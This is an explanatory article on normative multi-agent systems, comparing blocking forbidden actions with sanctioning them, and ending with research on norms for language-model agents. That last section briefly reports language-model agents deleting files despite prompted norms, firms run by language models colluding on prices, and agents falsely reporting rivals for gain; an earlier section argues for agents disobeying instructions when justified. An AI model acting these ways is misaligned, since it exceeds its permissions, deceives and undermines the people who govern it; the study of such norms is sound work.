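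In 1993, Jones and Sergot proposed that law, computer systems and many other organisations are all "normative systems", meaning sets of interacting agents "whose behaviour can usefully be regarded as governed by norms". Logrippo (2007), in *Normative Systems*, quotes this definition and largely accepts it, but points out that "forbidden" often has a different meaning in computing. People can still steal when the law forbids it, but traffic from a site that a firewall's rules forbid does not get through.

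*Regulated MAS*, by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, credits Jones and Sergot with distinguishing regimentation from regulation. It adds that a constraint nobody could violate would look more like a law of physics than a norm.

In his technical report, Sergot treats the choice between preventing violations and responding to them as a matter of implementation. He specifies separately when an attempted action is valid, which actions are permitted, and how the system deals with forbidden behaviour. A designer may decide to disable every forbidden action, but that decision belongs to the third specification and does not change the other two.

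One of Logrippo's examples is a hospital whose accounting department must not see patients' health histories. The hospital could have its database refuse such requests, or it could let them through and penalise the staff who made them. The prohibition is the same in both cases, so the hospital can switch from one to the other without rewriting its rules. It should keep the prohibition in the specification even if the database blocks these requests, so that if the block fails and an accountant reads a file, it still counts as a violation under the specification.

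### What a system can block

A system can block only the actions that pass through it. Noriega and colleagues give the example of a bank, which can prevent an account from being overdrawn but cannot stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the balance. Similarly, an online marketplace cannot make a seller post the goods. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, cite the return of library books as a norm that a designer cannot regiment.

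Designers can sometimes bring more of an activity inside the system. For example, if the marketplace holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive, the seller can still fail to post them but no longer gains by it. However, Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, consider the opportunities for effective regimentation "usually very limited", so they include sanctions in a specification.

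A designer can regiment a forbidden bid in an automated auction, meaning make it impossible, in two ways. The auction software can stop the message from being sent, or the designer can change the definition of a valid bid so that the message has no effect. Only the first method also stops a bidder who wants to clog the auction with messages.

Blocking can also leave agents stuck. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025), a paper on the logic of changing norms, describes a form of regimentation in which a blocked step leaves the system where it was. Suppose the file system works this way and both programs try to open the file at the same moment. Both attempts fail, and the system stays in state 00. If both programs try again at every step, neither ever gets the file, although no norm has been broken. The designer needs some way to break the tie, such as having the programs take turns.

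### Which norms a system can enforce as it runs

Even a system that can block any step cannot enforce every norm without side effects. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, studied this using "guards". A guard is a function that takes the run so far and returns the states the system may enter next. Ideally it prevents every violation, allows all compliant behaviour and never leaves the system without a next state. Enforcement is "perfect" if the runs the guard allows are exactly the runs that comply with the norm.

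How well a guard can enforce a norm depends on the type of norm. A safety norm requires that something never happen, such as both programs holding the file. Alechina and colleagues proved that a guard can perfectly enforce any safety norm in the class they studied if it can look far enough ahead. A liveness norm requires that something happen eventually, with no deadline. A guard can enforce such a norm if compliance is possible, but in general not perfectly.

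To see why, suppose a program that opens the file must eventually release it. However many steps the program has held the file, it has not yet broken this norm, because it may still release the file at the next step. A guard that never intervenes lets the program hold the file forever, but a guard that forces a release after ten steps also interrupts a program that would have complied at the eleventh.

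The usual remedy is to set a deadline. "Release the file within ten steps" is a safety norm because a program that breaks it does so at a definite moment. Similarly, a library lends books for three weeks instead of asking borrowers to return them some day.

How far ahead the guard must check depends on the system. Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction between two corridors. One is safe, and the other is one-way and ends three steps later in a forbidden room. A guard that checks only two steps ahead will let the robot into the one-way corridor. At the next step the guard will detect the forbidden room and block the only available move, leaving the robot stuck. A guard that checks three steps ahead avoids this. Alechina and colleagues use a six-state model with the same structure.

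Norms that forbid particular states can be enforced with less computation. The designer can work out in advance every state from which a violation is unavoidable and have the guard block entry to all of them. The guard then needs to look only one step ahead. The time this preparation takes grows roughly with the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions. Checking whether an arbitrary guard enforces an arbitrary norm is much harder, and nobody knows an efficient general method.

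These results assume that the guard has a complete model of the system, observes everything that has happened and can disable any step. A library meets none of these conditions for a book that a borrower has taken home.

### Weighing a block against a response

The case for blocking is strongest when a single violation does great and irreversible harm. If Sergot's two trains collide, a fine can't undo the harm to the passengers. The threat of a fine might deter a reckless driver, but it wouldn't stop a train whose driver didn't see the signal or whose brakes failed. A physical block can work against both unreliable and untrustworthy agents, and nobody has to determine afterwards who was at fault.

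Finding out can be difficult, as it was when both programs opened the file at once. Blocking that step makes it unnecessary to find out, and so does a repair that closes the file for both programs.

Regulation works better when violations are minor or reversible, or when the designer cannot foresee every case. Grossi and colleagues observe that people often assume regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient, although few have studied such assumptions formally. They propose letting an action go ahead and reversing it if it breaks a norm. If the norm forbids throwing a six, an ordinary block would have to prevent the player from throwing the die at all. With reversal, the player can throw, and the system cancels only the sixes. Databases similarly accept an update and then undo it if it conflicts with another. The method fails when the effects cannot be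 undone, as with collisions or secrets that somebody has already read.

A sanction also has to be the right size. It will not deter anybody if it is too small, and Grossi and colleagues note that a sanction that is too large leaves nothing to discourage further violations. If a library banned borrowers for life over one late book, a borrower who was a day late would have little reason to return it.

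Designers often combine the two approaches, leaving the violation possible but enforcing the penalty automatically. Artikis and colleagues mention an auction house where bidders who bid out of turn lose the power to enter other auctions. A library does the same if its self-service machine blocks loans to anyone with an overdue book.

### Regulation in a contract-net protocol

Artikis and colleagues show in detail how to specify a regulated system, using a version of the contract-net protocol, a standard procedure for allocating tasks among agents through bidding. A cartographer wants a region surveyed for oil and invites explorers to bid. The cartographer can then award the task to one explorer and reject the others, reject them all, or start another round. The winner must report the result, and the cartographer must pay for it.

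The specification has four levels, which for an explorer include these rules:

| Level | Rule |
|---|---|
| Capability | It can send any message at any time. |
| Power | Its bid is valid only if the cartographer has validly invited it, the task matches the invitation, bidding is still open and it has not already made a valid bid in that round. |
| Permission and obligation | It may perform an action exactly when it has the power to do so. If it wins, it must report the result by a deadline. |
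| Sanction | If it misses the deadline, the system records it as sanctioned. |

A cartographer who doesn't pay is sanctioned too. The sanction is only a mark on the record, with no penalty attached, so it will influence an agent only if other agents notice it. Artikis and colleagues chose these rules as an illustration, and a designer could easily change one level without changing the others. For example, the cartographer might have the power to issue a second invitation but be forbidden to use it.

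They tested the specification with the Causal Calculator, using one cartographer, three explorers, one task and at most two rounds. The program found no state in which an explorer had to report on a task it had not been awarded. A search of limited length is conclusive here because the longest possible run has 22 steps. No run can loop, since the states record the history of the protocol.

The example covers fewer violations than the table suggests. To keep the model simple, Artikis and colleagues leave out invalid messages. In this version, those are exactly the forbidden messages, so no agent in the model ever sends one. The only violations left are failures to act, such as not reporting or not paying. The model therefore cannot show what happens if an explorer floods the cartographer with invalid bids.

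The deadline makes a missing report easy to detect, but an explorer can meet its obligation by sending a report without surveying anything. Artikis and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic version would also need observable evidence that the work was done.

### When breaking the rule is right

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that intelligent agents should be able to disobey, whereas the work discussed so far treats a violation as something to prevent or put right. Constraining people is easier in a digital environment than in a physical one, which tempts designers to replace norms with constraints. Slavkovik and colleagues warn that replacing norms in this way can violate people's basic rights and make society less safe.

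Their safety argument is that, outside small controlled environments, nobody can write constraints that fit every situation. In one of their examples, a blind user tells a robot guide dog to go forward because the pedestrian light is green. The dog detects a car running a red light and moves the other way. If the designer had made obedience a hard constraint, the dog would have led its user into the road.

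Since some violations are justified, Slavkovik and colleagues want the response to depend on the reasons for a violation:

| Kind of violation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds to save time | Sanction, and an audit that may improve monitoring |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | Record the violation, but waive or reduce the sanction |
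| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images to get the ban changed | Sanction, and a review of the rule |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to flaunt their wealth | Sanction, with no influence on reform of the rule |
| Unintentional violation | An agent did not know about the rule | A milder response and clearer information |

This fits Sergot's distinction between whether an action is permitted and how the system responds to it. The emergency changes the taxi's sanction, but the taxi has still broken the speed limit and the violation is still recorded.

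The scheme depends on establishing why an agent did what it did, which is often hard. A justification must be relevant, consistent with the agent's account of events and not contradicted by reliable evidence, but a taxi could invent a medical emergency that nobody can disprove. Slavkovik and colleagues also did not build or test a system. They assume that the institution judging violations makes no mistakes, and they leave appeals to future work.

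Their claim about rights has less support than their claim about safety. It rests mainly on the value of civil disobedience, illustrated by activists who post images of breasts to challenge a platform's ban on explicit content. Software that blocked every such image would end this form of protest, but the activists could still criticise the ban in words. The loss would be more serious if the rule-maker also controlled other ways to object.

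The argument is harder to defend when even one violation would be intolerable. A train driver might have a good reason to enter the tunnel early, such as a fire beside the track. But every response in the table comes after the act, when the trains may already have collided. Suppose that out of 1,000 early entries, ten are justified and save one life each, while five others cause collisions that kill 20 people each. Blocking all 1,000 entries would save 100 lives and lose ten, so with these numbers blocking is clearly better, even though it sometimes prevents the right action. It would be worse if justified entries were common and collisions very rare.

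A designer can often reduce this conflict by choosing carefully what to block. Exceptions arise because most rules stand in for something else that matters. Speed limits, for example, are meant to prevent accidents, but sometimes driving fast saves a life. It is harder to imagine a good reason for two trains to be in a single-track tunnel at once. The designer could therefore block only the steps that would put both trains in the tunnel, and deal with other early entries through ordinary discipline. This ban is a norm about a state, so in the simple trains model a guard could enforce it by looking one step ahead. On a real railway, the guard would also need reliable sensors and enough warning for a train to stop.

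Slavkovik and colleagues could accept this, since they allow that complete constraints are feasible in small controlled environments. Their argument is much stronger against a city that physically prevents any car from exceeding the speed limit.

### Norms for agents built on language models

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language-model agents. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) compares these agents with older multi-agent systems, in which a designer could write a norm as an exact formula. Language-model agents usually receive norms as sentences in a prompt. Their training also makes them less likely to produce harmful text, which the paper describes as a kind of enforcement in advance.

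Under either method, the agent can still do what the norm forbids, so neither is regimentation in Jones and Sergot's sense. An agent prompted not to delete files may delete them anyway. To regiment the norm, the designer would have to give the agent an account without permission to delete files.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies sanctions instead. Language-model agents compete for rewards under norms stated in their prompts, and they can report one another. The simplest mechanism removes every reported agent, which then earns nothing for the rest of the run. Detection takes little effort because the agents do the monitoring themselves, but an agent that gains from a rival's loss can abuse the mechanism by reporting a rival that has done nothing wrong. The study therefore also examines more robust mechanisms.

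*Institutional AI* (2026) tests governance in a simulated market where two firms run by language models repeatedly decide how much to produce. The firms can collude by both producing less to keep the price high. The experiment compares firms without governance, firms under a "constitutional" regime and firms whose governance rules are published as a graph. Besides regimentation and enforcement, the paper discusses "meta-governance", revising the norms when the system as a whole fails. Slavkovik and colleagues similarly treat civil disobedience as a sign that a rule may need to change.

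*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats the choice between regimentation and enforcement as part of the architecture of a system whose agents manage buildings. The paper is a research agenda, not an experiment. According to the paper, existing software for checking building rules examines a design once, before construction. Agents that make decisions every day would need continuous checks on their behaviour.

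An agent that joins an existing community may not know its norms. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether a newcomer can work out a hidden norm while completing its own task in a simulated grid world. The norm might forbid certain places, restrict when an agent may act or determine who gets a shared resource. The newcomer can watch the other agents and see the public sanctions that follow violations, including its own. Seeing an agent sanctioned for entering a square gives it direct evidence of a norm, whereas a square that nobody enters might be forbidden or merely useless.
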